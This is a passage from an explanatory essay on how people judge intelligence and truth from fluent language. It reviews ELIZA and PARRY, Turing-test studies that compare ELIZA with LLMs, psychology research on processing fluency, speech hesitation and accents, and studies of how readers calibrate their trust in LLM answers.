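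The best-known story is about Weizenbaum's secretary. According to the 1967 paper, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum offered this as proof of how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding". In a retelling by Richard Wallace, who later wrote a chatbot, the secretary is instead outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the records of everyone's conversations.

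Some psychiatrists saw a use for such programs in treatment. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier work, wrote with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. In 1967 Weizenbaum replied mildly that psychotherapy was not his field and that technical problems would delay any such system for a very long time. By the time he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, he found the idea obscene. He also wrote in the book that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

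These reports are anecdotes. Weizenbaum had no comparison group and did not record what the users believed, and he told the stories to support an argument about the dangers of computers. They show that some people reacted strongly to ELIZA, but not how common this was or why. Even proposing automated therapy does not require believing that the program understands anyone, since a psychiatrist might think that patients benefit from putting their troubles into words regardless of who or what replies.

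### PARRY's test with psychiatrists

Colby later built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. It stored values for fear, anger and mistrust and raised or lowered them in response to what the interviewer typed, so a remark on a sensitive subject could make its later replies hostile. PARRY also did more with its input than ELIZA did. In a passage Shrager quotes, Colby explains that the program linked the interviewer's words to one of a set of stored meanings, which it then used to simulate paranoid thinking.

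In the early 1970s Colby and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview both PARRY and real patients over a teletype. They then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked them to pick out the program. The readers did about as well as they would have by guessing.

This was a real experiment, but the role made it easy for PARRY to pass. Psychiatrists expect a paranoid patient to be suspicious, evasive and preoccupied with one subject, so they could interpret an irrelevant reply as a symptom. The experiment is also an unusual example of the fluency error, because a psychiatrist who mistakes a program for a paranoid patient has not credited it with good reasoning. The result supports Colby's claim that PARRY's conversation resembled that of real patients, but it provides very little evidence about whether fluent language leads people to overrate a program's intelligence.

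### The ELIZA effect and the fluency error

The sociologist Sherry Turkle popularized the name "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to credit simple programs with understanding or feeling. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in the 1990s as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. His example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" after a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine was grateful, although it only displays a stored phrase.

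The cash machine shows how the ELIZA effect differs from the fluency error. The customer credits the machine with a feeling but draws no conclusion about how well it reasons, and the two stored words are hardly fluent language. The fluency error is narrower because it involves judging how well something reasons from its fluent language. But people can also make this error about a strong LLM that reasons well, whereas the ELIZA effect by definition involves giving a program more credit than it deserves.

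ELIZA is a poor test of the narrower error because much of its fluent language came from the user. In "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE", the program only changed the pronouns in what the user had typed. People who found such replies satisfying may have felt that someone was listening to them. The therapist role suggested attention and sympathy, which a good listener needs at least as much as skill in reasoning.

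The secretary's request is also ambiguous. She might have thought the program understood her. But people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is intelligent. She knew the program was a machine, and she may simply not have wanted her employer to read about her private life.

### Social habits, play and Weizenbaum's purpose

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social habits to computers automatically, even when they know what a computer is. In one experiment, participants used a tutoring program and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher's work when the teacher asks them directly. Yet the participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. If people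 are polite to a machine that they know has no feelings, then users' treating ELIZA as a confidant is weak evidence that they thought it understood them.

A second explanation is that users were playing along. Turkle found that some people tried to trick ELIZA into exposing itself as a machine, but that many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it, because they wanted to keep the conversation going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, similarly describes long conversations with ELIZA as a kind of fiction that the user helps to write. This explanation fits Weizenbaum's instructions well, since he had told users to act a part. His daughter Miriam objected to how he told the story about his secretary, which she heard as mocking the woman's stupidity. She thought he had missed how badly a person might need an outlet for her feelings.

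Neither politeness nor play explains why some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. These subjects seem to have falsely believed that a person was typing. Someone who believes that will naturally assume that the typist can reason, so it is hard to tell how much the fluency of the replies contributed to that assumption.

Historians have also reconsidered what ELIZA was for. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* gives the usual account that Weizenbaum developed the first chatbot. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types. The full title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The paper also proposes experiments, such as systematically worsening the program's replies to find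 the point where users stop believing in it. Weizenbaum outlined a companion paper on understanding and misunderstanding, but apparently never published it.

On Shrager's account, ELIZA became famous as a chatbot largely by accident. Soon after the paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby company, wrote his own version in the programming language Lisp, and it spread among AI researchers over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a version that owners of early home computers could type in. Most people therefore saw only imitations of DOCTOR, one example of what the ELIZA platform could do.

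Shrager makes a good case that Weizenbaum wanted to study his users, but a research tool can also be a chatbot. Shrager goes too far in suggesting that ELIZA was barely one, because Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going. Weizenbaum may have been shocked by how strongly people reacted to ELIZA, but contrary to the legend, the 1962 article and the proposed experiments suggest that he had expected a simple program to be able to fool them.

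Shrager also compares ELIZA with LLMs, which he says handle changes of direction and references to earlier parts of a conversation about as badly as ELIZA did. This was already an exaggeration in 2024, and it is much less accurate for the systems of 2026. ELIZA's script could not have produced a correct proof, or even a sum, so people's overrating of ELIZA does not show that they are overrating LLMs.

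### ELIZA in modern Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run experiments of roughly the kind Weizenbaum proposed, with ELIZA as one of the programs. Their paper *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online game in which players had to decide whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Players judged ELIZA human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5, a far more fluent LLM, in 20%. They judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games when it was given its best instructions, and judged real people human in only 66%.

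*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a stricter setup. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The judges were students at the university and workers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would choose the program as the human half the time. The researchers instructed some of the LLMs to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture.

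| Program | Judged human by students | Judged human by Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |

ELIZA's 23% may include many guesses as well as firm beliefs that it was human, because the judges had to choose someone. A judge who had no idea would still pick ELIZA half the time. If 46% of the judges had guessed and the rest had always been right, ELIZA would have won 23% of its games. But some of the judges who chose ELIZA were very sure, including one who reported 100% confidence.

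If fluent language were what persuaded judges, GPT-4o should have beaten ELIZA easily, but it won slightly fewer games. GPT-4.5 without a persona did better than ELIZA, though not by a statistically significant margin in either group. (There were only about 60 to 80 games for each of these programs in each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.)

The judges' explanations suggest why ELIZA did so well. Several judged it human because it did not behave as they expected an AI system to. One wrote that "they were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The judge with 100% confidence took ELIZA for a "typical confused person" who didn't know what to talk about. Another noticed that ELIZA was not helping and thought an AI would not know how to be unhelpful. These judges cited manner and attitude, and none praised ELIZA's command of English. One judge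 did credit it with "a sense of reasoning", because the two had disagreed about which of them was the judge and which the witness.

Across all the programs, the most common kind of reason judges gave was linguistic style, cited in 27% of games. They often meant informality or even mistakes, as in "they had a typo", so they clearly did not treat polished language as a sign of a human being, and the result is not evidence of the fluency error. The persona prompt told the LLMs to leave out apostrophes and final periods, use some slang, and mostly write fewer than five words at a time. GPT-4.5 won about twice as many games with this prompt as without it. The prompt also gave the model a personality and told it not to pretend to know much, so the writing style may not explain the whole difference.

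Judges asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk far more often. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something that "any AI should know". Jones and Bergen therefore treat the test as a measure of how humanlike a program seems rather than a direct measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that an LLM can pass for a person in a short conversation, but not that the judges thought it reasoned well.

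The 23% figure is also weak evidence of how Weizenbaum's subjects reacted. In 1966 hardly anyone had seen a computer reply in English, so a sensible answer might have seemed to require a person. The judges in 2025 knew chatbots as polite, knowledgeable and eager to help, so they could take ELIZA's evasions as signs of a person. ELIZA followed much the same rules both times, but people's expectations of machines had changed.

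## How people judge one another by fluent speech and writing

People judged each other by their language long before chatbots existed, and most experiments on this habit use human speakers and writers. The experiments concern two mechanisms. In one, which depends on processing fluency, people find a text easy to take in and conclude that it is true or that its author is clever. In the other, people notice that someone produces language without hesitating or searching for words and conclude that the person knows the subject.

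People who speak or write easily are not always easy to understand. A nervous speaker may haltingly explain something that is easy to follow, and an official may effortlessly write a paragraph that others find very hard to read. Judging people by how easily they produce language is closer to the fluency error than judging them by how easy they are to understand, because it starts from the language they produce. Judgments based on ease of understanding have a longer experimental record.

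### Ease of reading and judged truth

Many things that make a statement easier to process have nothing to do with whether it is true. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, give as examples the contrast between text and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colors that were easy to see (blue or red) and others in colors that were harder to see (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-see ones significantly more often.

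The effect of visual ease was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 54% of the time. Later experiments on visual ease produced effects from 0.12 to 1.65, so its size seems to depend heavily on the procedure. The effect of repetition is better established. People tend to believe statements they have met before, with an average effect of 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies.

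Silva and colleagues explain why repetition might be a reasonable sign of truth. People mostly tell each other things they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so a person is likely to hear the true version more often than any particular false one. There is no similar argument for trusting a statement because it is printed in easy-to-read blue letters. One proposed explanation is that the ease of reading makes readers feel they have heard the statement before, and they take that as a reason to believe it.

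People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christian Unkelbach showed participants statements that were easy to judge, with the true ones in faint colors and the false ones in strong colors, and told them after each answer whether they were right. Participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, and took faint lettering as a sign of truth. Silva and colleagues found this reversal harder to produce with repetition than with color, which fits the idea that repetition has a longer record of being informative. What people infer from ease therefore depends partly on what has accompanied it in their experience.

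### Long words and judged intelligence

Participants in these experiments judged whether a statement was true. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, instead studied how readers judge an author's intelligence. He first polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments, with different students, to test whether harder texts impress readers.

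| Text | Students | Easier version | Harder version | Rating, easier | Rating, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions essays | 71 | Original | Longest available synonym for every noun, verb and adjective | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Paragraph by Descartes | 39 | Simpler translation | More complex translation | 6.5 if attributed to Descartes, 4.7 if anonymous | 5.6 if attributed to Descartes, 4.0 if anonymous |
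| Sociology dissertation abstract | 85 | Shorter synonyms for long words | Original | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Admissions essay | 51 | Times New Roman | Italic Juice ITC, a hard-to-read font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Admissions essay | 27 | Normal print | Print from a printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The first row shows how confidently readers would accept or reject the applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent readers judged the author to be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

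In the dissertation experiment, Oppenheimer used a similar procedure to replace words with shorter ones, and ratings of the author went up (d = 0.44). This answers the objection that readers in the first experiment may have marked authors down because mechanical replacement from a thesaurus had garbled the text. In the font experiment, the words stayed the same, and a harder-to-read font lowered the author's judged intelligence (d = 0.48), even though Oppenheimer printed the instructions in the same font as the essay so that students would not blame the author for it.

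Low toner had a large effect in the opposite direction (d = 1.09). Oppenheimer argues that because low toner is easy to recognize, readers knew why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. In the Descartes experiment, believing that Descartes had written the passage raised the author's rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did (0.7 to 0.9 points).

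The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. A p value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the wording or font made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. If the direction of the difference isn't assumed in advance, Oppenheimer's test statistics give p values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for the main results of the first four experiments. All four differences are in the same direction, which adds some support, but none is convincing alone. The toner result has a lower p value, but it comes from only 27 students.

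Other experiments have found that harder prose impresses readers. According to *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Duangkamol Chartprasert reported in 1993 that readers thought bureaucratic writers more knowledgeable than plain writers, though not more trustworthy. *Business News Writing Style and the Perception of Readers on Source Credibility* (Jongyingjaroenwong, 2004) describes the bureaucratic style in Chartprasert's earlier work as having abstract nouns, jargon, passive sentences and noun phrases in place of verbs. It also cites a 1981 study in which teachers of English composition gave higher marks to essays full of noun phrases because the writing seemed mature and well organized.

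Jongyingjaroenwong's own experiment, a master's thesis that Chartprasert supervised, had the opposite result. She asked 144 Thai readers to read one business story in plain Thai and another in the complicated style of the business press. They rated the plain writer higher in expertise and understood the plain story better. Regular readers of business news, who were used to the complicated style, shared this preference. She also describes a 1979 study in which scientists and editors read a simple and a difficult version of a text, and had more respect for the writer of whichever version they read second.

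Difficult prose may affect readers in two ways, which may explain the conflict. It takes effort to read, which readers may hold against the author. But some difficult styles also resemble the way officials and academics write, and readers may have learned to associate them with education. Oppenheimer's thesaurus words made an essay harder to read without making it sound like the work of an institution. A formal letter from a public agency does sound institutional, and Government Technology reports that the researcher Elizabeth Linos attributes the success of formal government messages at least partly to the credibility of the source. This explanation fits the American results reasonably well, but it does not predict the Thai result.

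Readers who take jargon as a sign of high status may be mistaken about who uses it. In *Compensatory conspicuous communication*, Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) report nine studies and conclude that low status leads people to use more jargon to compensate.

### Smooth and halting speakers

In a 2013 study, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor used the same script to explain why calico cats are almost always female. The instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes in one video, and hunched over the notes and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about half of the material, and those who saw the halting version expected to remember about a quarter, but both groups actually remembered about a quarter. Students who saw the smooth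 version also rated the instructor as more knowledgeable and better prepared.

The videos differed in posture and eye contact as well as in speech, so the experiment does not show how much the speech alone contributed. Much of the later work has the same limitation. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (Carpenter, Northern and colleagues, 2019) defines lecture fluency as smooth, confident and well-polished delivery, which includes much besides language.

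Later experiments confirmed that fluency improves students' impressions of a lecturer, but their results on learning were mixed. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016), students watched a 22-minute lecture that the same instructor delivered either confidently or hesitantly. They rated the confident version higher, but their test scores did not differ consistently. The title of a study by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues states the same conclusion: *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) returned to the 2013 experiment and found that fluent delivery can also improve learning. Students who feel they learned more from a fluent lecturer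 are therefore sometimes right, though the 2013 result shows that they can greatly overestimate the difference.

An older and more famous study, published in 1973, used a lecture with little content. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor speak as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", supposedly an authority on the application of mathematics to human behavior. They gave him an article on game theory and coached him to turn it into a lecture full of double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, which he delivered with warmth and humor. Three audiences, totaling 55 people and made up mostly of professional educators, either heard the lecture or watched a recording. Their answers to a questionnaire were mostly favorable, and none of them noticed the deception.

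The Dr. Fox lecture is a memorable demonstration but a weak experiment. No comparison group heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, or a sound lecture from Fox, so the study cannot separate the effect of his delivery from the effects of his false credentials and the audience's politeness. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students. These students also rated it favorably, but when asked directly, most did not think they had learned anything. The original questionnaire had not separated enjoying the lecture from learning from it, so writers who cite the study as proof that a good speaker can pass off nonsense as knowledge overstate its findings.

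Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams isolated hesitation much better in 1995. They began with a known fact about memory, that people who cannot recall an answer often have an accurate sense of whether they would recognize it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Brennan and Williams wanted to find out whether listeners can detect it in someone else, which they called the feeling of another's knowing. Their study had three parts:

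1. Speakers answered general knowledge questions aloud, rated how sure they felt that they knew each answer, and then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions.
2. Listeners heard recordings of the responses and judged whether each speaker knew the answer. They gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or with a rising tone.
3. The researchers edited recordings so that the same words came after either one second or five. Listeners gave the quick answers higher ratings, and a pause containing "um" or "uh" lowered the rating more than a silent one.

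When the speaker gave no answer, the pattern reversed. A long pause before "I don't know" made listeners think it more likely that the speaker knew the answer but could not quite retrieve it. Listeners therefore treated delay as a sign that the speaker was searching their memory, and interpreted it differently depending on whether the speaker then gave an answer, rather than simply rewarding smoothness.

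This is the best evidence that treating fluency as a sign of knowledge can be sensible, since speakers in the recordings hesitated more when they were less certain. But it concerns a speaker's knowledge of one answer at one moment. A person who says "Canberra" at once probably knows the capital of Australia better than one who says "um… Canberra?", but need not be more intelligent. Some people also pause more than others regardless of what they know, so a listener who compares two strangers by their pauses may be hearing a difference in how they talk.

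### How well verbal ability predicts intelligence

Associating good language with intelligence has a statistical basis. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor they infer from this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. Vocabulary is one of its best single indicators. In the Wechsler scales, the most widely used intelligence tests for adults, vocabulary scores typically correlate with *g* at 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect relationship. A likely reason is that people learn most words by working out their meanings from context, which takes reasoning, though schooling and reading matter too.

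A correlation of 0.75 still leaves a lot of room for error. Take someone whose vocabulary score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. The best estimate of that person's general intelligence is 0.75 standard deviations above average:

expected IQ = 100 + 0.75 × 15 ≈ 111

The typical error of this estimate is √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66 standard deviations (10 IQ points). About 95% of people with that vocabulary therefore have an IQ between roughly 92 and 131. Most are above average, some are below, and a few are exceptionally able.

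The estimate also assumes that the judge knows the person's vocabulary score. A listener hears only a few minutes of talk, and nerves, tiredness and interest in the subject all affect how it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener's impression correlates at 0.5 with the speaker's vocabulary and is related to intelligence only through vocabulary. The impression then correlates with intelligence at 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38, and accounts for about 14% of the variation in intelligence.

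Real writing shows the same modest relationship. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments tended to get higher exam grades and higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But his own readers thought less of authors who used long words. The two findings are compatible, because able students may choose long words that fit, whereas the ones Oppenheimer substituted from a thesaurus did not fit. Writers therefore cannot make themselves seem more able simply by using longer words, and readers who penalize all long words will sometimes penalize able writers.

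Such a correlation also may not hold outside the population in which researchers measured it. Vocabulary tests are informative about adults who take them in their native language. An engineer who takes one in her third language will probably get a low score, which will be weak evidence of how well she reasons. The correlation is even less informative about a system, such as an LLM, that learned words differently from the way people do.

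### The cost to people who hesitate or have an accent

Delay, the cue that worked in Brennan and Williams's recordings, systematically misleads listeners when the speaker stutters. Stuttering interrupts the flow of speech but does not reduce intelligence or knowledge. A person who stutters may know the answer immediately and need five seconds to get the word out, and a listener who treats delay as uncertainty will mistake the answer for a guess. The same happens to people with aphasia. The error is harmful because someone with a lasting speech difficulty can face the same misjudgment in every interview, while a confident speaker who hesitates in one may speak smoothly in the next.

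An accent can also make speech harder to process. In 2010 Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar tested whether this makes statements less believable. Americans heard trivia such as "Ants don't sleep" from native speakers of English and from people with mild or heavy foreign accents, and marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimeter line. The researchers told the listeners that the speakers were only reading statements someone else had written, so a speaker's knowledge or honesty should not have mattered. The average mark was about 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones.

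In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told listeners that the study was about whether difficulty understanding a speaker affects belief. The listeners then believed mildly accented speakers as much as native ones but still believed heavily accented speakers less. Like Oppenheimer's readers with the faded print, they corrected for a difficulty once they knew its source, but only partly.

The original difference was about half a centimeter on a 14-centimeter line, and attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. Souza and Markman found no effect of accent on believability in experiments reported in 2013, and Stocker found none in Switzerland in 2017. In 2021 Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari reported that people in Britain were more likely to believe statements in a Polish accent after listening to that accent for some time. Because practice makes an accent easier to follow, this suggests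 that difficulty of processing is at least part of the cause. Prior exposure may also explain some of the failures to reproduce the effect, since listeners who often hear foreign accents would have less difficulty to begin with. Even so, the claim that an accent makes individual facts less believable is not well established.

The evidence that accents affect judgments of the speaker is stronger. In 2012 Jairo Fuertes and colleagues combined 20 studies that compared standard accents with foreign or minority ones, and found an average advantage for standard accents of about 0.8 standard deviations, several times the size of Reber and Schwarz's color effect. The advantage was largest for traits related to status, including intelligence and social class. Processing difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it, because listeners can look down on a regional accent they understand perfectly well.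 Listeners who seem to be judging fluency may largely be judging where the speaker comes from.

### When polished writing becomes cheap

Polished writing used to take skill and time, which gave readers another reason to respect it. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed versions of costly signaling, the idea that a signal is trustworthy if faking it takes more effort or resources than it is worth. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prose. Before generative AI, they argue, articulate writing usually required substantial education and editing, so polish was an imperfect but useful sign of competence.

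An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that getting a job is worth $300 to an applicant, and that a polished letter, closely tailored to the advertisement, is enough to get it. Writing one costs a capable applicant $100 in time and effort. A less capable applicant would need so much time and help that it would cost $400. The capable applicant writes the letter and the other does not bother, so the employer can tell them apart without testing either. In general, the signal works as long as:

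cost to capable applicants < value of the job < cost to less capable applicants

Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Now suppose a program produces an equally good letter for anyone for $1. Both applicants send one, so the employer learns nothing from it. This is a pooling equilibrium. Polish is now equally common in both groups, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The signal is lost because less capable applicants can now afford the letter too. If it cost $1 only for capable applicants and still cost the others $400, it would separate them as well as before.

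Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this change in 2025 with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise short jobs and workers apply with a written proposal. They used an LLM to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before LLMs were widely available, but not afterwards.

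Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications carried no information about ability. Compared with the market before LLMs, employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes from their actual choices. That fall suggests that people can stop relying on a fluency cue once it stops working. Employers on such a site have more opportunities to learn this than someone who reads an occasional well-written email from a stranger, because they see many applications and find out how the work turns out.

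Scientific papers provide a second case. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed more than two million manuscripts posted to three online repositories between 2018 and mid-2024. They used a statistical detector to estimate when each researcher had begun writing with an LLM. Researchers who seemed to have started using one posted about a third more papers in one repository, and over half more in the other two, than similar researchers who had not. The increase was especially large, between 43% and 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that writing in English had been holding many of them back.

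Kusumegi and colleagues also compared the complexity of the writing with whether a journal or conference later published the paper. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among manuscripts that showed no sign of LLM use, but with a worse chance among those that did. The detector can misclassify papers, and publication is an imperfect measure of scientific quality. Researchers who relied on LLMs most may also have differed from the rest in ways the study could not measure. But an editor who picked out promising manuscripts by their complex, polished English would have had some success with the first group and would have favored the weaker papers in the second.

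## How readers and raters judge fluent machine text

An LLM's answers are usually fluent whether they are right or wrong, and in experiments readers have been poor at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. It is harder to establish that the fluency misled them, because most of these readers also lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in an LLM's answers with a measure of the LLM's certainty. For multiple-choice questions, this measure was the probability the LLM assigned to the option it chose, which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had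 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The readers' confidence had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three LLMs, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

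Readers of the multiple-choice answers also thought the LLMs more accurate than they were. To measure this, the researchers grouped answers by the confidence that readers gave them and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = average of |confidence − share correct| across groups, weighted by group size

If readers are 80% sure of a group of answers and only half are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the overall error was about 29 points, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the LLMs were unsure of. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Readers who reasonably expected higher accuracy in everyday use would have looked overconfident on these questions.

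Participants' lack of knowledge explains much of their difficulty in spotting errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why they were so confident. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the LLM's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the LLM was right in 39% of those cases. Readers who know this little about a subject will struggle to find mistakes in any explanation, fluent or clumsy.

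In a second experiment, with 179 people, the form of the explanations affected readers' confidence in the answers. The researchers had the LLMs write explanations of three lengths and three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one 34. The briefest kind, with about 9 words, stated only the answer and the level of certainty. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest.

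Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers were using length as a shortcut. But a longer explanation also gives more reasons, so readers may have thought they were responding to stronger support. Length also differs from fluency, since "I am sure that the answer is A" is as grammatical as a full paragraph.

The strong effect of the wording suggested making the stated certainty match the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this with existing judgments, keeping only those where the explanation included "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low, or "I am sure" and its confidence was high. In these judgments, readers' calibration error was lower and their AUC was higher than with the default explanations, for all three LLMs.

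This remedy is promising because it needs only information already in the model. But no participant in the study used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence, and the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer. The warning would also fail whenever a model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer, because the model would then word that answer as certain.

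### True and fabricated summaries

Zhang and colleagues, who used costly signaling to explain why polished writing had lost its value, also tested whether readers could tell true summaries from invented ones. Each of the 81 participants read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers wrote the fabricated texts to match the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. One described silk production under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each participant saw one text with no signal, one under a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a panel that showed how many of its claims had support.

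| What accompanied the text | Fabricated | True | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

Without any signal, readers rated the fabricated texts slightly higher than the true ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers relied on fluency. Some participants' comments fit this conclusion. One participant, for example, judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

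The experiment cannot show that fluency caused readers to miss the fabrications, because every text was fluent. The researchers would have needed clumsy versions of the same texts to see whether readers believed the fabrications less. They had also excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the topics, and a reader who knew nothing about the history of silk would have missed the invented dynasty even if they ignored style. Average ratings of around 6 out of 10 suggest uncertainty more than trust.

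The choice of topics may also have hidden a real ability among readers to tell truth from invention. Of the texts shown without a signal, the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, while the only true one was about quantum computing, which readers may have found harder to believe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination of topic, truth and display.

The same problem complicates the results for the banner. The researchers argue that "Made with AI" labels make readers discount accurate text, and cite other studies that found this. In their own data, true texts scored higher with the banner than without any signal, though the two sets of texts covered different topics. Readers can't use the banner to work out which claims to doubt, since it is the same for true and false text.

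The evidence panel had a very large effect, but the researchers set it by hand. It always showed full support for true texts and none for fabricated ones. The result therefore shows that readers make good use of a panel that is never wrong. A real panel would need a program to calculate the support, and Zhang and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. An LLM splits the text into separate factual claims.
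2. The program runs a web search for each claim and takes the top three results.
3. It gives each result a weight, which is the reputation of the website multiplied by the cube of the match. The match is the share of the claim's capitalized words that appear in the search result. Reputation is 1 for sources such as government sites and Wikipedia, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others.
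4. It combines the weights into an evidence score between 0 and 1.
5. It has the LLM answer the original question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other.

A Wikipedia page that contains half of a claim's capitalized words, for example, gets a weight of 1 × 0.5³, or 0.125. The researchers tested the program on 200 answers from an LLM, 41 of which another LLM had judged false. The combined score had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. The evidence score alone had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the consistency check alone had an AUC of 0.60.

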